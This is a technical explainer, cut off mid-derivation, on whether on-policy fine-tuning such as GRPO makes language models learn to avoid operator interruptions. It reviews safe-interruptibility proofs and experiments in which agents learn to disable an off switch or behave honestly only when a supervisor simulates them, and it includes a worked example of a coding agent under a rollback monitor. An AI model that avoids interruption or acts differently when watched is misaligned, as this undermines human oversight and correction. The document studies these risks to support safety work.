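# Safe interruptibility in on-policy fine-tuning of language models

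## What is safe interruptibility, and how are language models fine-tuned on their own output?

An agent that learns by trial and error is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not teach it to avoid or seek interruptions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behavior to collect more of a numerical reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong proved that some learning algorithms have this property and others lack it. They left open the case of policy search, the family of methods that developers now use to fine-tune language models. No published experiment appears to have interrupted language models under the 2016 scheme and then measured whether they learned to avoid interruption, so the only evidence for these models is theoretical or indirect.

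Orseau and Armstrong begin with a warehouse robot. It can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Carrying is the more important job, which is why it pays more. But it rains half the time, and when it rains on a trip outside, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it in, and the robot earns nothing. A trip is now worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average. That is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay in. (The sum treats a round trip as one choice. The original diagram splits the trip into two moves, one of them unpaid, and if each move took as long as sorting a box, the robot would do better inside even in dry weather.)

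Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has chosen rewards that specify the task correctly, and ask how to keep the operator's interventions from biasing what the robot learns. The operator shut the robot down because of the rain, but this affects its learning in the same way as halving the reward for carrying boxes. They want an agent that learns as if it would never be interrupted again. It would still stop when the operator stops it, but it wouldn't plan around the possibility of being stopped.

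Orseau and Armstrong first treat an interruption as a change in the agent's behavior, not in its surroundings, so the learning algorithm processes the imposed actions as though the agent had chosen them itself. During an interruption, the agent follows an *interruption policy*, such as stepping back from a cliff or standing still. The rest of the time it follows its *base policy*, which training is supposed to improve. The *interruption probability*, here called q, is the chance that an interruption signal takes effect at a given step. Orseau and Armstrong describe this approach as solving half of the problem. The rest depends on how the algorithm learns from actions that did not come from the base policy.

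### Policies, returns and two ways of learning

A policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each action a after a history h of earlier actions and observations. Each step brings a reward r, and the agent tries to maximize its expected *return*, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step:

$$\text{return}_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k$$

Interruptions create two versions of this goal. The *uninterrupted objective* is the expected return of the base policy if no interruption ever occurred, and the *interrupted objective* is its expected return when interruptions occur as they do in training. A trip outside the warehouse is worth 1 under the first objective and 0.5 under the second. A safely interruptible learner learns the policy that maximizes the uninterrupted objective, even though its training data include interruptions.

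Whether this happens depends largely on whether the method is on-policy or off-policy. On-policy methods learn the value of the behavior that produced the data; off-policy methods can learn about a different behavior. Orseau and Armstrong compare two classic algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, which both keep a table Q(s, a) of the return to expect from action a in state s. After each step, both move the entry toward a target built from the reward and the next state s′:

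$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b)$$

In Sarsa's target, a′ is the action the agent actually took next, so if an interruption forced that action, the forced action goes into the estimate. Q-learning's target uses the best available action whatever the agent did, so the interruption doesn't affect it. This difference makes Sarsa on-policy and Q-learning off-policy, and the 2016 proofs show that Q-learning is safely interruptible but standard Sarsa is not. Fine-tuning a language model on its own output resembles Sarsa in being on-policy, because the model generates text and training makes the better-scoring text more likely.

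### Text generation as a decision process

Applying these ideas to a language model requires defining its states and actions. *RL in Name Only* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual account in order to criticize it. In that account, the state is the prompt plus every token (a word or piece of a word) written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old text with that token added, so the environment contributes nothing of its own. An episode ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a maximum length. A verifier then checks the answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

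Samineni and colleagues object that this is barely a sequential problem. Since the state is only a list of past actions and the reward comes once, at the end, they argue that the model in effect makes one large choice, a whole response to a given prompt. Such a problem is called a contextual bandit. This description fits a model answering a mathematics question, but it fits less well once the model calls tools, because search results and program output enter the history from outside.

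Actions by such agents have two levels. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that picks an action in the environment, such as a click on a web page, and spells it out token by token. The reward still usually arrives only at the end, and the paper sets γ = 1, so the return is the final score. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, whether a single answer or a long run of tool calls and observations.

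### One step of GRPO

Most recent work on agents uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to improve the model from scored rollouts. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) calls it the predominant algorithm in the field. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected reward. GRPO removes this network and compares rollouts with each other instead.

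A step begins with a prompt x, for which the current model π_old generates G rollouts y₁, …, y_G. For DeepSeekMath, G was 64. A reward model or a verifier gives each rollout a score R_i. The trainer then computes a *group-normalized advantage*:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here R̄ is the mean of the group's scores and σ_R their standard deviation.

When a rollout is scored only at the end, all its tokens get the same advantage. For example, if one rollout in a group of four scores 1 and the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token of the successful rollout then gets +1.73, and each token of the failures gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of the successful text and lowers that of the failures. If all four rollouts score the same, the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero, so some implementations, such as the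 one in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), add a small constant to the denominator to keep the division stable.

The update itself works with the ratio between the probability that the model now gives a token and the probability it gave that token when it wrote the rollout:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

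Here θ stands for the model's weights. The ratio is an *importance weight*, a factor that corrects for data having come from a different distribution than the one of interest. From it GRPO computes a term for each token:

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \tilde\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}$$

where ρ̃ is the same ratio clipped, that is, held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Training maximizes the expected average of these terms, taken first over the |y_i| tokens of each rollout and then over the group:

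$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i,\,t} \frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\Big]$$

Clipping removes the incentive to change the model too much on one batch. Once a token from a good rollout is more than 1 + ε times as likely as it was, making it even likelier does not improve the objective. The same is true of making a token from a bad rollout even less likely once it is less than 1 − ε times as likely as it was. DeepSeekMath made a single update per batch of rollouts, so every ratio equalled 1 at the moment of the update, the clip had no effect, and the method was strictly on-policy. Large systems are less strictly on-policy. In the agent training described in *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large Chinese language model, rollouts keep running while the weights change, and the trainer discards those that began under too old a version.

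The last term, β D, is the *KL penalty*. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here how far the trained model has moved from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates it at each token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})} - 1$$

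which is zero when the two models agree on the token and positive otherwise. DeepSeekMath used β = 0.04. PPO for language models normally subtracts its penalty from the reward, token by token, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that this may discourage long answers, since the charges add up. GRPO puts the penalty straight into the loss, so it never touches R_i or the advantage. The reference need not stay where it began, either. For DeepSeek-R1 the developers periodically replaced it with the latest version of the model.

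### Which current recipes keep the KL penalty

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the KL term as part of the standard GRPO loss. Practice in 2026 is less settled, and a KL term in a printed formula is weak evidence that the penalty is active. *DeepTool* (2026), a paper on reasoning with tools, includes the term in its objective but sets its coefficient β to 0.0, which turns the penalty off. Xue and colleagues also include the term, as does the paper that calls GRPO predominant, but the equations alone don't show how strong the penalty is.

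Several recipes drop the KL penalty. GLM-5's developers removed it from the reasoning stage to speed up improvement, and their objective for agent training has no KL term either. (The β = 2 in GLM-5's settings bounds the mismatch between the software that samples text and the software that trains on it, and is not a KL coefficient.) *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty because a second model would not fit in the memory of two H100 processors. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematics with tools, also omits it.

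Papers that keep the penalty and state its coefficient use a small one. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses 0.0001 for its GRPO baseline. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps DeepSeekMath's 0.04 in its controlled experiments but measures divergence from the snapshot that generated the rollouts, because those models start from scratch and have no separate reference. Penalizing divergence from that snapshot reduces how much the model changes at each step but doesn't keep it close to its starting point.

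DeepSeek's latest design, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is harder to classify. The company trains specialist models with GRPO, at settings close to its earlier ones, and then merges more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. The final model generates its own rollouts and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. The loss is a KL divergence, but it pulls the model toward the specialists. If a specialist had learned from interruptions to avoid them, distillation would tend to pass that habit on to the final model.

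The evidence on how the KL penalty affects performance is mixed. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO without the penalty collapsed when reward came only at the end of a task, with errors rising as training went on. *Learning to Present* (2026) reports a slide-making agent that ended up calling a single tool repeatedly, and lists the lack of a KL penalty (β = 0) as one of three causes. Another was a badly designed bonus for each successful step, which may well have been enough by itself. In the web-agent runs of *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), however, changing the KL weight moved the success rate by at most two percentage points, and not reliably. These papers are a small sample, but they show that an analysis of interruptions that assumes a KL penalty would miss much of current training, including GLM-5's.

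### Four events that can interrupt a rollout

In the 2016 scheme, an interruption replaces the agent's actions with others. Several events in language model training might be called interruptions, but some of them only end the recorded sequence without replacing any actions.

Orseau and Armstrong had in mind the case where an operator overrides an agent. For example, a person, or a monitoring program acting for one, might take over from a coding agent in the middle of a task by cancelling its next command and ordering a rollback. These actions replace the ones the model would have taken. If the rollout continues afterwards, its final score depends partly on actions the model didn't choose.

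Forced insertion of tokens does the same on a smaller scale. A sampling program might cut the model's reasoning short by writing the end-of-reasoning marker into its output, and then let the model continue. The program, rather than the model, chooses the action at those few positions. The closest documented practice is the handling of tool output in GLM-5's agent training, where only tokens that the model generated enter the loss. The parallel is imperfect because tool output is an observation, whereas a forced token replaces an action the model would otherwise have chosen.

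Truncation ends a rollout at a limit on tokens, steps or time, without replacing the missing actions. Samineni and colleagues describe a decision process in which the length limit is a rule of the task, and a response that reaches it without an answer earns a reward of 0. Developers often want the model to learn from truncation. DeepSeek-V4's reasoning modes give answers of different lengths because they were trained with different length penalties and context windows, and Xue and colleagues subtract a penalty that starts at a set fraction of the limit and grows to 1 at the limit. The developers of Aryabhata 2 instead used *masking*, which set the loss of truncated answers to zero so that the model would not learn from unfinished work.

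An infrastructure abort also merely ends the record, for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a sandbox crash or a scheduler reassigning the processors to a more urgent job. The GLM-5 team logs the cause of each failure and excludes rollouts that failed because their environment crashed. If more than half of the group is still valid, the trainer replaces the excluded rollouts with copies of valid ones; otherwise it drops the whole group. DeepSeek-V4's system saves every token as the model produces it, so that a halted rollout can resume where it stopped. Starting again would favor short answers, which are more likely to finish before the next halt. A resumed rollout follows the same probabilities as an uninterrupted one, so the model can't learn anything from the pause.

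If the rollout does not resume, the 2016 scheme can still apply if we treat the ending as an interruption policy that does nothing until the episode is over. The reward then matters a great deal, because if the trainer scores the stopped rollout 0, it counts as a failure in its group, much as a rained-off trip counts in the robot's average.

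## What did Orseau and Armstrong prove, and under which conditions?

Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, that standard Sarsa is not, and that a small change to Sarsa's update rule makes it safely interruptible. The proofs assume a small, finite world that the agent can explore forever, which is very different from the conditions under which a language model is trained.

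### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme consists of an *initiation function* I(h), an interruption probability q_t that can change from step to step, and an interruption policy π^INT. The initiation function gives the probability that the agent should stop following its own policy after history h. The history includes everything the agent has observed, so I(h) can depend on a signal from an operator's remote control or a sensor reading that places a robot at the edge of a cliff.

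The *interruption operator* turns any base policy π into an interruptible one by mixing it with π^INT:

$$\text{INT}_q(\pi)(a \mid h) = q_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - q_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Suppose an operator has pressed the stop button, so I(h) = 1, and q_t = 0.9. If the interruption policy always stops and the base policy would have stopped with probability 0.2, the agent stops with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92.

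Orseau and Armstrong stress that q and I belong to the agent, not to its environment. These terms describe how the agent responds once somebody has pressed the button, not how often people press it. They make this choice because the optimal policy depends on the environment. Treating interruptions as part of the agent leaves the environment, and therefore the best policy, unchanged. If interruptions were part of the environment, Q-learning would learn to avoid moves that led to them, as it avoids any other move with bad consequences.

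In practice, this depends on which action the learner records. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small grid in which an agent walks through a corridor to a goal. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends. A button off the direct path disables the interruption. Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, learned to ignore the button, but only after the researchers changed their code so that it learned from the action carried out ("up") rather than the one it had proposed ("left"). A learner that records "left" is trained on data in which the agent tried to go left and didn't move, as if the corridor itself had blocked it.

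Ignoring changes to one's actions is not always desirable. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested several algorithms on a version of this grid and on another where the agent can drink whisky on the way to its goal. The whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored both kinds of change. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer could get the right behavior in both cases by treating the operator's override as a change to the action and the drunkenness as part of the environment.

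### The definition of safe interruptibility

To define safe interruptibility, Orseau and Armstrong let one policy generate the history and then ask how well another would do from there. Write V^π′(h) for the expected return from following policy π′ after history h, and π* for the optimal policy in the environment. A policy π̂ is an *asymptotically optimal extension* of a policy π if, on the histories h_t that π generates,

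$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \big[\,V^{\pi^*}(h_t) - V^{\hat\pi}(h_t)\,\big] = 0$$

with probability 1. In words, if π̂ takes over from π late enough, it does almost as well as the optimal policy would from the same point. There is also a weak version, which only requires the average of this gap over time to go to zero.

A base policy π is *safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of q_t rising to 1 for which π is an asymptotically optimal extension of INT_q(π). Here π stands for the whole learning agent, whose behavior changes with its history. Safe interruptibility depends on how well the base policy would do if interruptions stopped, given the experience gathered by the interrupted agent. The warehouse robot may earn very little reward while people keep carrying it in from the rain and still be safely interruptible, as long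 as it learns what to do on the assumption that nobody will carry it in again.

An agent that already follows the optimal policy trivially satisfies the definition of safe interruptibility, because it has nothing left to learn from interruptions. A developer could therefore train an agent without interruptions and let an operator interrupt it only after training. The theorems address the harder case in which people interrupt the agent while it is learning. The definition also allows interruptions to bias the agent for any length of time, provided the bias eventually disappears.

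### A two-state counterexample

Orseau and Armstrong show with a small example that an agent that maximizes reward given that interruptions happen is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense.

The example has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In s₁, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent in s₁, while action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to s₂. In s₂, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0. Interruptions occur only in s₂, where they force the agent to take b.

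Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a. It collects 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With interruptions, the second reward arrives only with probability 1 − q. Even if every later reward were 1, the same policy would be worth no more than

$$1 + \gamma(1-q) + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma} = 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75$$

when q = 0.5, and less when q is higher. The agent can instead take b forever. It then never enters s₂, nobody ever interrupts it, and it collects 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

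So the agent that maximizes reward under interruption chooses b. If the interruptions stopped, it would still choose b and lose 0.2 compared with the optimal policy, and this gap never shrinks. Starting with rare interruptions doesn't help, because the formula above equals 2 − q/2 for any q, which falls below 1.8 once q exceeds 0.4, and the definition requires q to rise to 1.

In this example, different policies maximize the interrupted and uninterrupted objectives, so an algorithm that maximizes the interrupted objective cannot also maximize the uninterrupted one.

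### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning's target always uses the best next action, so interruptions affect which table entries the algorithm updates and how often, but not the value toward which each entry moves. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the entries converge to the same values as without interruptions. In the two-state example, the entry for a in s₁ converges to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the entry for b to 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, whatever q is, so the base policy learns to choose a.

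Sarsa's target includes forced actions. For a fixed q, its table therefore converges to values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\, q I(s')\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi^{\text{INT}}} Q(s',a') + \big(1 - q I(s')\big) \max_{b} Q(s',b) \Big]$$

The interruption probability appears in the equation, so it affects the solution. In the two-state example with q at 0.5 or above, the entry for a in s₁ is at most 1.75 and that for b is at least 1.8, so Sarsa learns to stay out of s₂.

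Orseau and Armstrong repair this with a variant they call Safe Sarsa. At every step, it samples a next action a′ from the base policy and uses this in its update, even when an interruption makes the agent do something else:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha_t\big[\, r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a')\,\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})$$

Here α_t is the step size. The update still credits r_t to a_t, the action the agent carried out, so the agent also learns about actions that the operator forced. A forced action no longer affects the estimated value of the action before it. As the base policy comes to choose the best-valued action, the table converges to the same values as in Q-learning, independently of q.

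The repair is easy because Sarsa keeps a table of action values, so it can look up the value of an action that was not taken. A language-model trainer that has only the final scores of whole rollouts would need a substitute for this table.

### How often an operator may interrupt

If interruptions always took effect in some state, the agent might never try the other actions there and so never learn their values. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep q below 1 during learning. But they also want the agent to obey interruptions, so they require q to rise to 1 in the limit.

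Their exploration condition adapts a standard one called GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The base policy must eventually choose only the actions with the highest estimated value, and the interrupted agent must still visit every state and try every action there infinitely often. They show that this works for an agent that explores at random with probability ε_t and otherwise takes the best-valued action, under the schedule

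$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{c}{\log t}, \qquad q_t = 1 - \frac{c'}{\log t}$$

where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. A second schedule depends on n, the number of visits to the current state, with ε = c/√n and q = 1 − c′/√n.

The second schedule shows why q can't rise too quickly. With m actions available, the chance that the agent explores, isn't interrupted and picks a particular action is at least ε(1 − q)/m, which equals cc′/(mn). The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. If 1 − q shrank like 1/n instead, the sum would be finite and infinite exploration would no longer be guaranteed.

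The logarithmic schedule raises q very slowly. With c′ = 1, q reaches 0.9 after about 22,000 steps and 0.95 after about 485 million. Under the other schedule, q reaches 0.9 after 100 visits to a state, with visits counted separately for each state. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) use similar schedules in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and point out that these schedules cover the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step. With rarer interruptions, q could rise faster.

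Orseau and Armstrong also proved a result for a much larger class of environments, including ones in which a mistake can be permanent. The agent in this result is an idealized one that no computer could run, based on a design by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. It goes through a list of all computable deterministic environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits its experience, and occasionally explores for a stretch of random steps. With q_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), it is safely interruptible in the weak sense. They offer this as a counterexample, in principle, to the worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown, but it is little evidence about agents trained by other methods.

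### The conditions

The table lists the conditions that the proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa rely on.

| Condition | What the proofs need it for |
|---|---|
| An interruption overrides the agent's action, and the learner records the action carried out | The environment, and so the optimal policy, stays the same with or without interruptions |
| The interruption probability stays below 1 but rises to 1 | The agent can explore while it learns and obeys in the end |
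| The agent visits every state–action pair infinitely often | Every entry in the table has time to converge |
| The base policy becomes greedy in the limit | Correct values lead to optimal behavior |
| The learning target doesn't depend on interruptions | The table converges to the same values for any q |
| The environment is finite and communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other | No mistake is permanent |
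| Step sizes decay, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares | Updates can correct any initial error, and random noise averages out |

The fifth condition distinguishes the algorithms, since standard Sarsa can satisfy all the others and still fail. The rising schedule matters less for learning. Langlois and Everitt later proved that Q-learning converges to the optimal uninterrupted values under any rule for changing its actions, even one that inspects the agent's whole policy, as long as the agent keeps visiting every state–action pair.

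Language models can't satisfy that last requirement literally. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and a training run visits almost none of them even once. Neural networks can still learn because they treat similar texts similarly, but the 2016 proofs don't cover this kind of learning, so they wouldn't apply even to a faithful language-model version of Q-learning.

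### What about policy search?

Orseau and Armstrong end by saying it is unclear whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and they give policy search as an example. They don't prove a theorem either way. One of the two works they cite for policy search is Ronald Williams's 1992 paper on policy-gradient learning, the family of methods that includes GRPO.

A year later, Leike and colleagues, including Orseau, stated more definitely that on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa and policy gradient are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification can sometimes make them so. They cite the 2016 paper for this, but that paper proves it only for Sarsa. Their own experiment provides some evidence. They trained A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, on the corridor grid for a million steps, and it learned to press the button that disables the interruption. The effect on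 its score was small, about 4 points on a task where reaching the goal gives a reward of 50. They ran 20 random seeds and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs.

Langlois and Everitt argue more generally that all black-box policy-search methods use only the total reward that a policy earns. Evolution strategies, for example, vary a policy's parameters and keep the changes that score better. If an operator overrides some of the policy's actions, the total reward reflects the overrides, so the policy that maximizes it is the one that copes with them best. This follows directly from the definitions. In Langlois and Everitt's version of the corridor grid, evolution strategies and standard Sarsa learned to disable the off switch, while Q-learning and Safe Sarsa (which they call Virtual Sarsa) did not.

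These results also show that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy is only a rough guide to whether it ignores interruptions. Safe Sarsa ignores them even though it is on-policy, since it learns the value of its own base policy. Langlois and Everitt conclude that an algorithm's response to interruptions depends on the objective it satisfies once it has converged.

Langlois and Everitt also built an environment in which the agent could do a task in simulation or in reality, and could earn extra reward in either by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If it chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy and forced it to abort if the simulated agent exploited the flaw. In all 100 runs, evolution strategies, a policy-search method, learned to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which is worse than avoiding an override. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa tried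 to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept catching them and they earned less reward. Langlois and Everitt call these two methods arguably preferable because their behavior makes the flaw obvious.

### A test for a single update

The 2016 definition concerns the policy an agent learns in the limit. El Mhamdi and colleagues needed a different definition because they studied several agents learning at once. Such agents often never settle on a fixed policy, and each agent's optimal behavior also depends on what the others are doing.

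They illustrate the problem with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Both cars get more reward for going fast. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns from Adam's interruptions to follow too closely, even though Bob never interrupts it, and Adam stops braking.

Their definition, *dynamic safe interruptibility*, keeps the exploration requirement and replaces optimality with a condition on each update. Given the current table, state and action, the distribution of the next table must not depend on the interruption probability:

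$$P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t, q) = P(Q_{t+1} \mid Q_t, s_t, a_t)$$

Q-learning satisfies this for a single agent, because its update uses only the reward and the next state, and these depend only on the current state and action. Safe Sarsa also satisfies it, but standard Sarsa doesn't, because its update also uses the next action, which may come from the interruption policy.

With several agents, even Q-learning can fail if each agent sees only its own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match. Interruptions force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1, explores with probability ε and is interrupted with probability q. When the first agent plays 0, they match with probability (ε/2)(1 − q). With ε = 0.1, this is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when q = 0.9,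 so the first agent's estimate of the value of playing 0 depends on q. For the first agent, interruptions of the second are part of the environment, which the 2016 scheme does not allow.

The remedy is to tell every agent when any agent is interrupted, and to delete those steps from the data before learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, with this *pruning*, Q-learning agents that see only their own actions become dynamically safely interruptible. The proof requires that, given the state and the actions, interruptions are independent of the reward and the next state. If the operator interrupted only when a step turned out badly, deleting those steps would make the bad outcome seem impossible. The result also covers only the deletion of single steps; deleting whole episodes can bias the learner, as *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows with a small example.

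A condition on each update suits language-model training better than a condition on the limit. Developers stop training after a finite number of steps, usually while the model is still changing. A guarantee about the limit allows any amount of bias at that point, so it doesn't constrain the model they release. A condition on the update applies at every step. For a language model, one could hold the weights fixed and test whether the distribution of the next update, given a history and the action taken there, changes with q. This test extends the 2017 definition, which covers only tables of values, and none of the 2017 theorems apply to it.

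Even if an agent passed the test, interruptions could still change its final policy, because they affect which states it visits and so which values it updates most often. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a system with several possible equilibria more likely to reach a particular one. They also warn that a neural network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into, and suggest training more often on experience gathered long after the last interruption. They ran no experiments. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, suggested adding some and asked how to verify safe interruptibility for an on-policy learner.

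## Why does an on-policy learner take interruptions into account?

A policy-gradient method makes actions more likely when they came before high scores and less likely when they came before low ones. If interruptions lower a rollout's score, training discourages the actions that led to them. This happens even if the trainer removes every token that the operator forced, because the model's own tokens still receive the score of the interrupted rollout.

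### The policy gradient with interruptions

REINFORCE, the algorithm in Williams's 1992 paper, is the ancestor of PPO and GRPO. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives its standard form. With one score R(τ) at the end of each rollout τ and no discounting, the objective and its gradient are

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\big], \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

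The gradient follows from the log-derivative trick, which rewrites the gradient of a probability as the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The log-probability of a rollout is a sum with one term for each action and one for each response from the environment. The environment's terms don't depend on the weights, so their gradient is zero. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that each rollout then gives an unbiased sample of the gradient, one that equals the true gradient on average.

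The following extension to interruptions is an original derivation and not a published result, though each step is standard. Let z_t = 1 if an interruption takes effect at step t and z_t = 0 otherwise, and suppose that the trainer records z_t. As in the 2016 scheme, an interruption takes effect after history h_t with probability q I(h_t). The action then comes from the interruption policy; otherwise it comes from the model. So each step multiplies the probability of the rollout by

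$$\big[q I(h_t)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a_t \mid h_t)\big]^{z_t}\, \big[(1 - q I(h_t))\, \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\big]^{1 - z_t}$$

Only π_θ depends on the weights. Taking logarithms and differentiating removes everything else, and the gradient of the interrupted objective is

$$\nabla J_q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t (1 - z_t)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

The factor 1 − z_t masks the forced tokens. A REINFORCE trainer that applies this mask and changes nothing else follows the exact gradient of the interrupted objective. The model therefore still learns whatever behavior earns the most reward when interruptions happen, although masking stops it from learning to imitate the interruption policy.

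Grouping the terms by history shows where the interruption probability enters:

$$\nabla J_q(\theta) = \sum_h d_q(h)\, \big(1 - q I(h)\big) \sum_a Q_q(h, a)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

Here d_q(h) is the probability that a rollout reaches history h, and Q_q(h, a) is the expected final score after action a, including the effect of any later interruptions. Setting q = 0 gives the gradient of the uninterrupted objective. Interruptions change which histories the model reaches, how often it acts in them, and each action's expected final score. The change in Q_q is the most serious because it can reverse which of two actions has the higher expected score.

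Masked REINFORCE also fails the single-update test based on El Mhamdi and colleagues' definition. When the weights, history and action are fixed, the size of the update still depends on the final score, whose distribution depends on q.

### What happens if forced tokens stay in the loss

If the trainer treats forced tokens as the model's own, the expected update gains an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\big(R(\tau) - b\big) \sum_t z_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

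The number b is a baseline, such as the average score, which trainers subtract to reduce noise. Subtracting a fixed b doesn't change the expected update for tokens that the model sampled, because the model's probabilities always sum to 1 and so the baseline's effect averages to zero. This effect doesn't average to zero for forced tokens, because a different policy chose them. Training therefore makes forced tokens more likely when the rollout scores above the baseline and less likely when it scores below.

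Suppose a coding agent can test a fix on a copy of a database, which scores 0.6 on average, or on the live database. On the live database, it can either run the fix, which scores 1, or roll back, which scores 0. It currently picks the live database half the time and, once there, runs the fix with probability 0.8. A monitor interrupts half of the live attempts just before the agent decides whether to run the fix, and forces a rollback.

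The table gives the expected gradient for the log-odds of each choice, with the average score as a fixed baseline. A positive number means training makes the choice more likely. The interrupted rollout scores 0 in one version and 1 in the other, where a person finishes the task after the rollback.

| Choice and score after interruption | Uninterrupted objective | Forced tokens masked | Forced tokens kept |
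|---|---|---|---|
| Use the live database (score 0) | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Roll back (score 0) | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Use the live database (score 1) | +0.05 | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| Roll back (score 1) | −0.08 | −0.04 | +0.01 |

When interrupted rollouts score 0, the agent learns to avoid the live database even with masking, although the live database is the better option without interruptions. When a person finishes the interrupted task instead, the agent learns to favor the live database more strongly than it should, because being interrupted there now earns reward.

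Masking does help with the decision to roll back. The agent learns more slowly, because it makes only half of these decisions itself, but it learns in the right direction. If the monitor forces a rollback, the forced tokens are left unmasked and the rollout scores 0, the agent learns to avoid rolling back, and it does so 3.5 times as fast as with masking. If a person finishes the task, the agent instead learns to roll back more often, even though its own rollbacks score 0, because the trainer credits it with the person's work.

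### When the trigger depends on the weights

The derivation assumes that the model's weights affect the trigger only through the text. This holds for a monitor that scans the transcript for dangerous commands, and for a random timer. If the monitor cancels a command that the model has already written, only the replacement is forced. The command's tokens still belong in the loss, because the model sampled them and they caused the interruption.

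A monitor that reads the model's internal activations violates the assumption, as does one that interrupts when the model gives its own tokens low probabilities. The trigger is then I_θ(h), and the exact gradient contains a further term for each step:

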